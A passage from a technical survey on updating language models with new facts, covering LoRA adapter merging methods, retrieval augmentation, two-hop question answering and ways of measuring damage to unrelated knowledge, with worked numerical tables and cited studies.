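The next table applies these rules to two small changes. TIES keeps the three largest entries of each, and DARE drops half of them.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 8 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
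| Second change | 6 | −7 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain average | 7 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| TIES | 7 | −7 | −5 | 0 |
| DARE, one possible draw | 8 | −7 | −5 | 1 |

In the bottom left corner, −5 and 3 nearly cancel in the plain average. TIES keeps the larger entry and discards the other, so the second adapter loses that part of its change. DARE dropped the 3 in this draw, but it could have dropped the −5 in another. Over many draws, DARE's results average out to the plain average, so any benefit must come from fewer collisions in each merged model.

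TIES and DARE usually produce a high-rank matrix that doesn't fit into a small adapter, so the experimenter has to add it to the model's weights or approximate it with a low-rank matrix. The choice of merge rule may not matter much, since four rules have scored within about a point of each other.

### Merging adapters when a question arrives

Averaging hundreds of adapters would leave almost nothing of each, but a program can merge only the few relevant to the current question. Parametric retrieval augmentation (PRAG), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2025, prepares one adapter for every passage in a collection. A language model rewrites the passage and generates questions and answers about it, and PRAG trains a small adapter on this text. When a user asks a question, the program searches for the closest passages, merges their adapters and adds them to the model, so the passages can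 be left out of the prompt.

Storing a separate adapter for each fact takes a lot of space. A rank-2 adapter for the feed-forward matrices of Llama-2-7B has 2.9 million parameters and takes up 5.8 megabytes. One adapter for each WikiBigEdit fact would take up 2.9 terabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for the vectors of a retrieval store.

DyPRAG avoids storing and training all these adapters. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that turns a passage directly into an adapter. The language model reads the passage and produces a vector for the passage's last token. The network takes this vector and a layer number, and computes *A* and *B* for that layer. It learned from 4,800 examples to imitate adapters that PRAG had trained in the usual way. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model,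 DyPRAG took 0.75 seconds per question on one test set, compared with 1.2 seconds when the passages were in the prompt.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, scored by word overlap with the correct answer. The first column averages four question sets that supplied the network's training examples. IIRC is a separate set, and the model received passages known to be relevant to its questions.

| | Four question sets | IIRC |
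|---|---|---|
| No passages | 31.9 | 13.2 |
| Passages in the prompt | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| DyPRAG adapters only | 36.2 | 18.2 |
| Both | 43.7 | 57.9 |

Averaged over the four question sets, using the adapters alone worked better than putting the passages in the prompt. But the passages come mostly from Wikipedia, which was probably in the model's training data, and adding them to the prompt lowered its score slightly. The average is therefore weak evidence about learning new facts. The IIRC question set is more informative because putting the passages in the prompt raised the score there by 30 points. Turning them into adapters raised it by only 5, so the adapters apparently carried little of the passages' content.

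Combining passages in the prompt with merged adapters worked best, perhaps partly because of the length of the answers. Word-overlap scores penalise long answers, and Tan and colleagues found that DyPRAG made answers shorter. An experimenter could separate the effect of length from that of added facts by combining the passages in the prompt with adapters made from irrelevant passages.

PRAG gives every retrieved adapter the same weight, even if one passage contains the answer and the others are beside the point. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FCPRAG*, added a small network that sets the weights for each question. It compares the question's vector with each passage's vector and gives each of the *N* passages a score *sᵢ*. It also predicts two numbers for the question as a whole, a temperature *τ* and a gate *g* between 0 and 1. The weight of passage *i* is:

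*wᵢ* = *g* × softmax(*sᵢ*/*τ*) + (1 − *g*)/*N*

The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A low temperature puts more weight on the highest score, and a gate near 0 makes the weights nearly equal. Finally, FCPRAG multiplies the weights by *N*, so three equally weighted adapters would each be merged at full strength instead of one third.

With Llama-3-8B on the question set 2WikiMultiHopQA, using a trained network to set the weights raised the score from 37.1 to 41.4 when the model used only adapters, and from 42.4 to 47.0 when it also had the passages in its prompt. An untrained network that set the weights at random scored 37.1 and 42.3, so the improvement came from the learned weights.

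To train the network, Zhu and colleagues merged all the adapters for a question, removed one at a time and recorded how much the score dropped. They also tested each adapter by itself. The two methods' rankings of the adapters were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.01. They agreed on the best adapter for 67 percent of the questions, but many of those may be ties in which no adapter made a difference. Testing adapters one by one is therefore a poor way to decide which to merge.

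Merging more adapters did not reliably help. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, going from three passages to five lowered FCPRAG's score from 29.9 to 28.2 when it used only adapters. With the passages also in the prompt, the score rose from 27.4 to 35.1.

Scores from the two studies are not comparable. For Llama-3-8B without passages, Tan and colleagues report 8.0 on the question set PopQA, while Zhu and colleagues report 36.4. Both studies find that, on average, 8-billion-parameter models work best when they use both the adapters and the passages in the prompt. There is therefore little reason to make an adapter for each short fact, such as those in WikiBigEdit, because the main attraction of these methods is a shorter prompt, and stored question-answer pairs are already short.

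### Why merging can preserve what adapters learned

Whether the model still recalls a fact after merging depends on the fact's *margin*, which is the correct answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses margins to explain why merging works.

They study a much simpler system than a language model, a single matrix that multiplies an input vector and picks the class with the highest score. They assume that the inputs of different tasks are at right angles to each other, or nearly so, and to the inputs from the original training. They also assume that training penalises large values in *A* and *B*. Under these conditions, the best adapter for a task is built entirely from that task's own inputs, so it has no effect on the inputs of any other task. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the changes for two tasks, *x*₁ is an input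 from the first, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the merging weights, then:

(*w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂) *x*₁ = *w*₁*D*₁*x*₁

Merging shrinks the margin for *x*₁ but cannot make it negative, so the answer stays correct.

The weights still matter, because a small margin is easily lost. Suppose one adapter has a margin of 8 on its task and another has a margin of 2 on its own. Equal weights of 0.5 leave margins of 4 and 1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 make both margins 1.6, which raises the smaller one from 1. Xu and colleagues derive the weights that maximize the smallest margin and use them in a merging method called MaLoRA, which needs no further training. In their tests on image and text classification, it matched or beat several other merging methods.

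The theory also describes a trade-off like the one between the two merge weights in WikiBigEdit. A very strong penalty keeps the adapter at zero. As the penalty weakens, the adapter grows, the margin on the new data increases, and the margin on the old data decreases.

The theory's assumptions fit new facts only loosely. Questions about the mayors of neighbouring towns are far from orthogonal, so one adapter can easily affect another's answers. The theory also requires a rank at least as high as the number of classes in the new data. If every possible answer counts as a class, a batch of WikiBigEdit has thousands of classes, while the adapters had rank 4.

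The assumption about the original training matters most for facts that replace older ones. In the theory, the original weights give every class the same score on a new input, so there is no old answer to overcome. Suppose instead that a model favours Tomas Reed over Ines Okafor by 3 points, and that full training would shift the scores by 8 points, putting Okafor ahead by 5. With a merge weight of 0.25, the shift is only 2 points and Reed still leads by 1. In this example, Okafor overtakes Reed only if the merge weight is above 3/8, whereas any positive weight would put Okafor ahead if the model had no initial preference.

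Real models don't respond so proportionally to a change, but the example fits the results from Fu and colleagues, where merging lowered scores by 15 points on false claims and about 3 on recent facts. Most of WikiBigEdit's updates add new facts, so a merge weight that worked well there may be too low for replacing old ones. Anyone choosing a merge weight should therefore test it separately on questions that the model already answers with the old fact.

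## Questions that need two facts

A model can correctly name Ines Okafor as the mayor of Varnholt and Elmsee as the place she comes from, and still fail when asked where the mayor of Varnholt comes from. The podcast example from WikiBigEdit has the same structure. It combines two updates, (podcast, named after, iPod) and (iPod, manufacturer, Apple), into the question "Who is the manufacturer of the entity after which the podcast is named?" The iPod, the *bridge entity* that links the two facts, does not appear in the question.

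### Why the search misses the second fact

Retrieval compares the question's vector with the vectors of the stored questions. A crude version counts shared words. Without small words such as "who" and "after", the two-hop question has four words: manufacturer, entity, podcast and named. The table applies the cosine formula to three stored questions, giving each word the value 1. The wording of the last two is invented.

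| Stored question | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| What device is the podcast named after? | podcast, named | 2/(√4 × √3) = 0.58 |
| Who is the manufacturer of the iPod? | manufacturer | 1/(√4 × √2) = 0.35 |
| Who is the manufacturer of the Walkman? | manufacturer | 1/(√4 × √2) = 0.35 |

The first fact scores highest because the two-hop question repeats both its subject and its relation. The second fact shares only its relation with the question, so it ties with every other manufacturer question in a store of half a million entries. A real embedding model also captures related meanings, and may place "podcast" near "iPod" because the two words often occur together. But nothing in "Where does the mayor of Varnholt come from?" would help it rank the entry about Ines Okafor's birthplace above the entries about other people's birthplaces.

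Thede and colleagues measured how often each fact reached the prompt. The search found the first fact for fewer than half of the two-hop questions, the second even less often, and both for only about 10 percent. They retrieved two entries per question, so a single wrong entry left room for only one of the facts.

These rates limit how much the models could have gained from better reasoning. The untouched models scored 40.1 percent on two-hop questions. If the questions with both facts in the prompt were of average difficulty, answering all of them correctly would have raised the overall score by only about 6 points (0.10 × 59.9).

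### When both facts are in the prompt

Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did little better than with the first fact alone. The two correct entries left no room for others, so irrelevant entries cannot explain this. The prompt contained two possible answers, "iPod" and "Apple", and the model had to choose the right one.

Some of the failures are probably due to how the questions are written. The instructions that Thede and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini include a sample question asking who owns "the instance of Intelligent Land Investments", with the answer "Entrepreneur". Questions like this are hard to answer even when both facts are available.

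The models also had to answer immediately. If the scoring used teacher forcing, as the evidence suggests, they could not write "The podcast is named after the iPod" before naming the manufacturer. Models of this size can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps, but not reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) put pairs of invented facts into the prompt of Llama 3 8B Instruct, mixed with facts about ten other couples. The model answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for models trained from scratch, which were asked for a birth year that depends on an unnamed intermediate person. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent. With 500 tokens of background text, they lost most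 of their advantage over guessing.

A new experiment can separate failures to find the facts from failures to combine them by asking every two-hop question in three ways. In the first, the model uses the ordinary search. In the second, the experimenter puts both correct facts in the prompt, so any improvement shows how much accuracy was lost because of the search. In the third, the model also reasons in writing before it answers, so any further improvement shows how much accuracy was lost by answering immediately.

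### Small changes in the two-hop scores

The next table compares changes in the two-hop and locality scores, in percentage points from the untouched models.

| | Two-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval augmentation | +8.5 | +9.1 |
| LoRA merging | +7.3 | +10.7 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning without Mistral-7b | +1.2 | −2.5 |

Retrieval and merging gained no more on two-hop questions than on locality questions, so their gains are not evidence that the models combined facts.

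Excluding Mistral-7b, fine-tuning did 3.7 points better on two-hop questions than on locality questions. This difference is small compared with the variation between batches, which had a standard deviation of 9 to 10 points for each of the four remaining models. It also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve combining two facts. "Apple" is the answer to one of the training questions, and training on it makes "Apple" a more probable answer to any question about a manufacturer.

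Before any updates, a model's two-hop accuracy closely followed its accuracy on the second fact alone. Thede and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can answer the two-hop questions if it knows the individual facts. But the question about the second fact and the two-hop question have the same answer, so an answer that is easy to guess would raise both scores.

### Why separately learned facts don't combine

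The clearest evidence comes from facts that no model could have seen before. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 married couples and gave each two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two OpenAI models on these facts, with 30 wordings of every question. The training data also included two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the couples, so the models had examples of how to combine the facts. They kept the other 243 couples for testing.

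The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered the new two-hop questions well when they could reason in writing. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct cities no higher probability than cities taken at random from other test answers.

One possible cause is the order in which the model retrieves the facts. It processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it must retrieve Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If training stored the facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would still be in a usable order, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 and the second only into layers 12 to 24, but the model still could not combine them.

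The bridge entity may have to play two roles. Training on the first fact teaches the model to output the name "Hay", while training on the second teaches it to recall a birthplace when "Hay" appears in the input. In the two-hop question, the name never appears as text, and the internal state that would lead the model to output "Hay" may not work for recalling facts about her. This would also explain why written reasoning helps, since it makes the name part of the input.

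Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea with LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each test case changed a fact about a familiar entity, such as a person's citizenship, and had its own rank-8 adapter. The models recalled 97 to 100 percent of the new facts. What happened next depended on the position of the new fact in the chain:

- When the new fact came last, its object was the answer, and fine-tuned models were right 81 to 89 percent of the time.
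- When the new fact came first, as in "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?", they were right about 30 percent of the time. Before the change, the same models had answered 51 to 55 percent of these chains correctly from their original knowledge.

Shi then looked at the models' internal state at the words "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second lookup stops using it, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 percent of questions before fine-tuning and 38 percent after. The model could name the new country but often still looked up facts about the old one. The second lookup still worked when it had the right input. Replacing the state with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name raised Qwen's accuracy from 21–28 percent, depending on the training method, to about 55 percent.

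This led to a training method called LEGIBLE, which adds a loss term that pulls the model's internal state towards the one produced by reading the new name. It raised accuracy on chains that begin with the new fact to 62 to 71 percent. Adding practice questions that require reasoning, a more common remedy, left accuracy at 27 to 34 percent.

LEGIBLE also worked with 20 facts in one adapter. Each fact linked an invented person to a real thing, so the original model already contained the second fact of each chain. Llama-3-8B answered 49 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 17 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. When the questions named the real thing directly, it answered 67 percent correctly, a rough upper limit for the two-hop score. A WikiBigEdit batch, however, has tens of thousands of facts. The method also relies on what the original model has learned about the bridge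 entity, so it should work much better for the iPod than for Ines Okafor, about whom the model has no information.

### What a model has to see in training

Studies with small models suggest that a model can use a fact as the second step of a chain only if the fact played that role in training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop examples, and improved only partly if just the second fact had. It failed if it had seen the second fact only by itself. They found that when the model recalls a single fact, its upper layers only convert a finished answer into output, so these layers never learn to look up the fact from a bridge entity, the entity that links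 two facts.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit with 100,000 invented biographies in plain English. With the best mixture of training texts, a small GPT-2 model correctly answered 76 percent of new two-hop questions about people who had also appeared in two-hop texts during the original training. For everyone else, it answered only 1 or 2 percent, whatever the mixture. Without such texts in the original training, LoRA fine-tuning on two-hop questions did not improve results for the people left out, at any rank tested.

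Adding facts with LoRA usually means training on each fact alone, which is the situation in which these models fail. The largest of these models had only 774 million parameters, however, and bigger models do somewhat better when the second fact comes from their original training. In Balesni and colleagues' version of the test with real entities, Llama 3 8B answered about 20 percent of two-hop questions without step-by-step reasoning. In a WikiBigEdit chain, the second fact may or may not come from the original training. The models almost certainly knew who makes the iPod before the update, but many other second facts were new.

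Some researchers change the model's design to a looped one, in which text passes through the same layers twice and the second pass can use the result of the first. Zhang and colleagues got large improvements with this design, including 74 and 62 percent on the two hardest kinds of question with a Llama-style model and real-world facts. Zhang and Chen (2026) report less encouraging results in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. When they trained models to predict every token, as is normal for language models, an ordinary looped model answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. Their improved version got better and then worse as training went on, although it still recalled both facts. These designs require training a new model, so they don't help someone updating an existing one.

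Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to put related facts in the same training text. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could then answer some two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning, though irrelevant text between the facts could lower its accuracy. For Varnholt, the training text could include the sentence "Ines Okafor, who comes from Elmsee, is the mayor of Varnholt." However, someone has to predict which facts users will want to combine.

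### A test in which fine-tuning beat retrieval

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* seems to contradict WikiBigEdit. Yang, Song and colleagues tested retrieval and LoRA on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B. They wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended, and also used QASC, an established set of science questions that require combining two facts.

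For retrieval, they split Wikipedia articles into pieces of up to 1,000 tokens, found the 20 closest to each question, and used a second model to pick the best four for the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices for 20 epochs, with one set trained on the plain text of the articles and another on questions with answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 2024 events. Guessing would score 25%.

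| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned on text | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned on questions | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

Retrieval added 38 to 43 points on recent events and 24 to 36 points on the QASC science subjects, where the models had already learned some of the facts. Training on plain text added only 4 to 7 points on the events, but the learning rate of 0.00001 may have been too low. In other experiments, with Qwen3 models, Back and colleagues got the best results from a rate fifty times as high.

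Fine-tuning on questions scored highest on both sets, but its training questions closely resembled the test questions. Yang, Song and colleagues cut the event descriptions into 200-token pieces and asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 to each write two multi-hop questions about every piece. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's. Four questions about such a short passage will often ask for the same facts, and sometimes for the same combination of facts. A model could then answer a test question by remembering a combination from training, without joining two facts. WikiBigEdit's training data contains no two-hop questions.

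Learning to answer multiple-choice questions probably helped too. The fine-tuned models had an added output layer that could only choose one of the answer options, and training taught them to use it. On QASC physics questions, which don't depend on recent news, the same kind of training raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.4 to 80.6 percent. Much of its improvement on questions about the 2024 events may therefore have come from practice with the format. Training on questions about half of the passages and testing on the other half would show how much.

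The test was also easier for retrieval than WikiBigEdit was. Both facts needed for a question came from one short passage, so a single search could find both.

These results therefore support training on questions when users will ask similar ones. They provide little evidence about whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately.

### Splitting the question and searching in rounds

The search problem becomes much easier if the program asks for one fact at a time:

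1. Ask the language model to split the question and write the first part: "What is the podcast named after?"
2. Search the store with this question, and let the model read the answer, "iPod".
3. Put the answer into the second part: "Who is the manufacturer of the iPod?"
4. Search again and answer "Apple".

Both searches now use a question close to a stored one, and the missing name appears in the second search. Thede and colleagues searched only once per question, so their two-hop scores don't measure what retrieval can do with this procedure. We can make a rough estimate from their paraphrase score of 84.3 percent, since each part is a plainly worded question about one fact. If the two steps succeed independently at that rate, both succeed about 71 percent of the time (0.843 × 0.843), compared with the 48.6 percent that retrieval scored with one search. The estimate is probably somewhat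 high, because the scores seem to include partial credit and the model will sometimes split the question wrongly.

The program can also search in rounds. It searches with the full question, the model reads the results and decides what is still missing, and the program then searches for that. This doesn't require a complete plan at the start, which helps when the number of steps is unclear. It makes sense to retrieve more entries in the first round, because a single search with the full question found the first fact less than half of the time. Each extra round requires another search and another response from the model, and an early mistake carries over. For example, if the first answer is "iPad", the second search will find the wrong manufacturer.

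If the facts come from a database such as Wikidata and the store keeps the original triplets, the second search doesn't need vectors. The program can take the object of the first triplet, iPod, and look up every triplet that has iPod as its subject.

### Reasoning before answering

When facts are stored in the weights, the simplest remedy is to let the model write the bridge entity before it answers. All four models in Balesni and colleagues' main experiment did far better this way, with no change to the stored facts. Their training data included worked examples for the 450 demonstration couples, which showed the models how to reason about such facts. A model trained for ten epochs on only short answers, as in WikiBigEdit, may have learned to skip the reasoning. Mixing a few thousand worked examples into the training data would be a reasonable precaution.

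Written reasoning makes answers longer and slower, and the answers must be scored as free-form text. It also can't supply missing knowledge. If the adapter has lost the mayor's name, the model will reason from the wrong person.

### Merging passages round by round

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *MergePRAG*, combine searching in rounds with the merging of retrieved passages into the weights. Earlier methods of this kind searched only once. Their procedure repeats five steps until it reaches an answer:

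1. The language model writes a sub-question.
2. A search finds passages for it.
3. A separate network turns each passage into a small module of key and value vectors, which fits into one layer of the language model.
4. The program merges the modules from this round, then merges the result with those from earlier rounds.
5. The model answers the sub-question and continues.

The merge across rounds keeps only the part of a new module that is at right angles to the earlier ones. If *u* is an earlier module and *v* a new one, written as vectors, the part that remains is:

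*v* − ((*v* · *u*)/(*u* · *u*)) *u*

With *u* = (2, 0) and *v* = (3, 1), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5, so the program subtracts (3, 0) and keeps (0, 1). The new module then has no component along the earlier module's direction, so it can't overwrite what that module added there. But if a later passage corrects an earlier one, the subtraction could remove part of the correction.

On multi-hop question sets, Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed ordinary retrieval and earlier methods that put passages into the weights. They also found that orthogonal merging worked better than the other merge rules they tried. Splitting the question also helps ordinary retrieval, so the fairest comparison is with a system that searches in the same rounds but keeps the passages in the prompt.

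There is some evidence that this rival would do well. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the two ways of supplying passages, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and HotpotQA questions that depend on a bridge entity. The model scored 9.0 without passages, 14.7 with passages as adapters, 24.0 with passages in the prompt and 25.3 with both. An earlier version of the study, *The Role of Parametric Injection* (2025), reports that the adapters did worse because they lacked factual detail, although they helped the model understand passages in the prompt. Missing detail is a serious problem for a chain of questions, because the second search needs the exact name that the first one found. MergePRAG uses a different kind of module and may preserve more detail.

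## Damage to unrelated knowledge

An update that successfully teaches a model a new fact can still damage its other knowledge and skills in several ways, each of which needs its own test. Suppose a model has learned that Ines Okafor is mayor of Varnholt. It may now also name her as mayor of Elmsee, where Karl Brandt is still in office. It may also have lost facts it learned from an earlier batch, or become worse at unrelated skills such as arithmetic or programming.

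| Damage | Test |
|---|---|
| Changed answers to similar facts | Ask about neighbouring facts before and after the update, and compare the answers question by question |
| Forgetting of earlier updates | Keep a sample of questions from every batch and ask them again after each later batch |
| Loss of general skills | Run standard tests before and after, such as GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) or HumanEval (short programming tasks) |

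WikiBigEdit covers the first two. Thede and colleagues list general performance among the things an update should preserve, but none of their five scores measures it. Their results therefore don't show whether a model can still do arithmetic after half a million facts have been added.

### How a rising locality score can hide losses

The study formally defines an update as local if the model gives the same answer to every locality question as it did before any updates. However, the scores it reports are for accuracy, which rose by 9 points with retrieval and 11 with merging, probably because the models learned to answer with a bare name. Accuracy can rise this much even if the model now gets many questions wrong that it used to get right. For example, a model that answers 450 of 1,000 locality questions correctly before the update and 550 after it could have lost 200 correct answers and gained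 300.

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Wrong before | 190 | 360 | 550 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has gone up from 45 to 55 percent, yet the model has lost 90 of its 450 correct answers, which is a fifth. The change in accuracy is only the difference between gains and losses:

change in accuracy = gained − lost = 19% − 9% = 10 points

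The same ten points could also come from 100 gains and no losses, and the accuracy alone can't tell the two cases apart.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, recommend counting answers that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Average accuracy can hide the losses. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. After training, 3.56 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by only 0.05 points. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test by 6.5 points, but 9.1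 percent of the answers went from right to wrong.

Applying the formal definition literally would not be much better, because it would count a corrected mistake as damage, and also a change from "It was named after Jocasta" to "Jocasta". The most useful figure is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after the update, 80 percent in the example. Putting the same few sample answers in the prompt before and after the update also helps, because the prompt then shows the expected form from the start and the update can improve the results less by teaching it.

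Multiple-choice tests need a correction for luck. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest among *k* options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that it will lose by chance alone as:

(1 − accuracy before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before the update, and the second is the share of wrong answers after it. With four options and an unchanged accuracy of 60 percent, their product is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5 percent. Some of the 3.56 percent in the Qwen experiment may therefore be guesses that came out differently after the update. Short free-form answers mostly avoid this problem because a model rarely guesses a name correctly.

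### Adding up to 3,000 facts to Llama-3.1-8B

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tracked lost knowledge fact by fact. The researchers wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts, and put each one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct several times, with a different set of sample answers in the prompt each time. The model always answered 2,732 of the questions correctly, sometimes answered 3,931 correctly, and never answered the other 14,373 correctly.

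They then trained rank-1 adapters on 1, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 3,000 of the facts the model never got right, and asked all the questions again. In some runs they added one or ten well-known facts for every new one, or one or ten paraphrases of every new question. The table shows results for the two largest updates, in percent. "Slipped" is the share of facts that moved to a lower category, for example from always right to sometimes right. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA consists of trick questions that many people get wrong.

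| New facts | Added for each | Learned | Slipped | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 500 | nothing | 100 | 19.5 | 64.9 | 29.0 |
| 500 | 1 known fact | 99 | 19.1 | 65.5 | 29.7 |
| 500 | 10 known facts | 97 | 21.3 | 55.4 | 29.6 |
| 500 | 10 paraphrases | 100 | 25.0 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| 3,000 | nothing | 98 | 23.5 | 57.9 | 29.4 |
| 3,000 | 1 known fact | 92 | 20.2 | 62.3 | 25.7 |
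| 3,000 | 10 known facts | 48 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 26.3 |
| 3,000 | 10 paraphrases | 99 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 30.5 |

Even a rank-1 adapter could store nearly all the new facts, but learning 3,000 of them lowered the model's MMLU score by about 10 points. Adding one known fact to the training data for each new one recovered more than 4 of those points. In every update of ten or more facts, this mixture gave a higher MMLU score and fewer slips than training on the new facts alone, though often by a small margin.

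Ten known facts per new fact were too many to add to the training data. With 3,000 new facts, this ratio led to the fewest errors on unrelated facts, but the model had learned fewer than half of the new facts, and an adapter that learns less also does less damage to existing knowledge. MMLU scores fell further than when no known facts were added.

The amount of training may explain much of this. Every run lasted ten epochs, so eleven times as many examples meant eleven times as many training steps, about 20,600 instead of 1,900 for the largest update. The learning rate, 0.001, was also high. The experiment can't separate the effect of what was added from the effect of longer training. Training on ten wordings of each fact helps with reworded questions, but anyone who does this should probably use fewer epochs and run a general test during training.

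No mixture of training data was best on every measure. Adding paraphrases lowered the TruthfulQA score less than adding known facts did. When the training data paired each of 3,000 new facts with one known fact, the score fell to 25.7 percent, close to the result of guessing among the four or five options. Even training an adapter on a single fact lowered the score from 38.2 to 35.9 percent.

The scale is also small. Three thousand facts are 0.6 percent of WikiBigEdit, and the adapters learned them all at once, with no later batches. A smaller set of runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern of losses.

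### Drifting towards a few answers

After training on only ten facts with no extra data, the model scored 61.5 percent on MMLU, lower than after training on 500. It also began to repeat the same answers. When Pletenev and colleagues asked each question with ten different prompts, the model answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, or about once in every 22 answers. The number of different answers fell from 48,136 to 22,804. The variety returned with 100 new facts, so the model probably learned a few names from the ten examples, repeated for ten epochs, without learning as well when to use them.

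In the ten-fact run, these overused answers accounted for 29 percent of the cases in which the model went from always right to never right. With 500 new facts and as many known ones, they accounted for 1 percent, while answers the model had learned for a different question accounted for 23 percent. Naming Ines Okafor as mayor of Elmsee would be such a mistake. Pletenev and colleagues also found that 81 percent of the losses involved the same broad type of subject or answer as some training fact. That figure is weaker evidence, because 500 randomly chosen facts will cover most of the common types.

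The original model declined to answer 15 percent of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on ten or more facts, it almost never declined. Accuracy scores don't distinguish refusals from confident false answers, but the difference matters to users, so refusals are worth counting too.

Some of the losses may not be real. For one person's birthplace, the model's answer changed from "Iran" to "Tehran". This counted as a loss, but "Tehran" may just be a more precise answer. Reading a sample of the lost answers is the easiest way to estimate how many are like this.

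### Retrieval changes answers without changing weights

Retrieval can affect answers to unrelated questions even though it leaves the weights unchanged, because it changes the prompt for every question. The decline on reworded questions from older batches shows that a growing store can do damage. Thede and colleagues write that updates stay local with retrieval because the weights don't change, which is true in the sense that switching the search off restores the original model exactly.

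In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) measured how adding new facts affected a model's general skills. They added 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 to Llama-2-7B-chat, by either training or retrieval, and tested it on seven established question sets unrelated to the news, mostly about science and common sense. For retrieval, a BM25 search put either the closest article or the five closest pieces of articles in front of every question.

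Both versions of retrieval lowered the average score more than every training method except one, which used synthetic instructions and also taught the model little about the news. Light training even raised the average. Abonizio and colleagues suspect the scoring caused this, since it compares the probabilities of the answer options and may favour models just trained to predict ordinary text. Scores generally fell again as they trained the models on more rewritten versions of the articles.

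This is a harsh test of retrieval because the program couldn't reject every article as irrelevant. Even a question about which material conducts heat came with a news report. The training methods were forms of continued pre-training, and the study doesn't mention LoRA. It therefore shows what retrieval does when nothing filters the results, but not how a LoRA adapter would have compared.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced inside five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, how an irrelevant article affects an answer the model already knows. Their running example places different texts before "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how each text changes the model's raw score (logit) for "Berlin".

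| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

Raw scores are logarithmic, so a fall of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth (*e*^2.3 ≈ 10) against any word whose score hasn't changed. A seemingly harmless sentence about computers did almost as much damage as a false statement about Germany.

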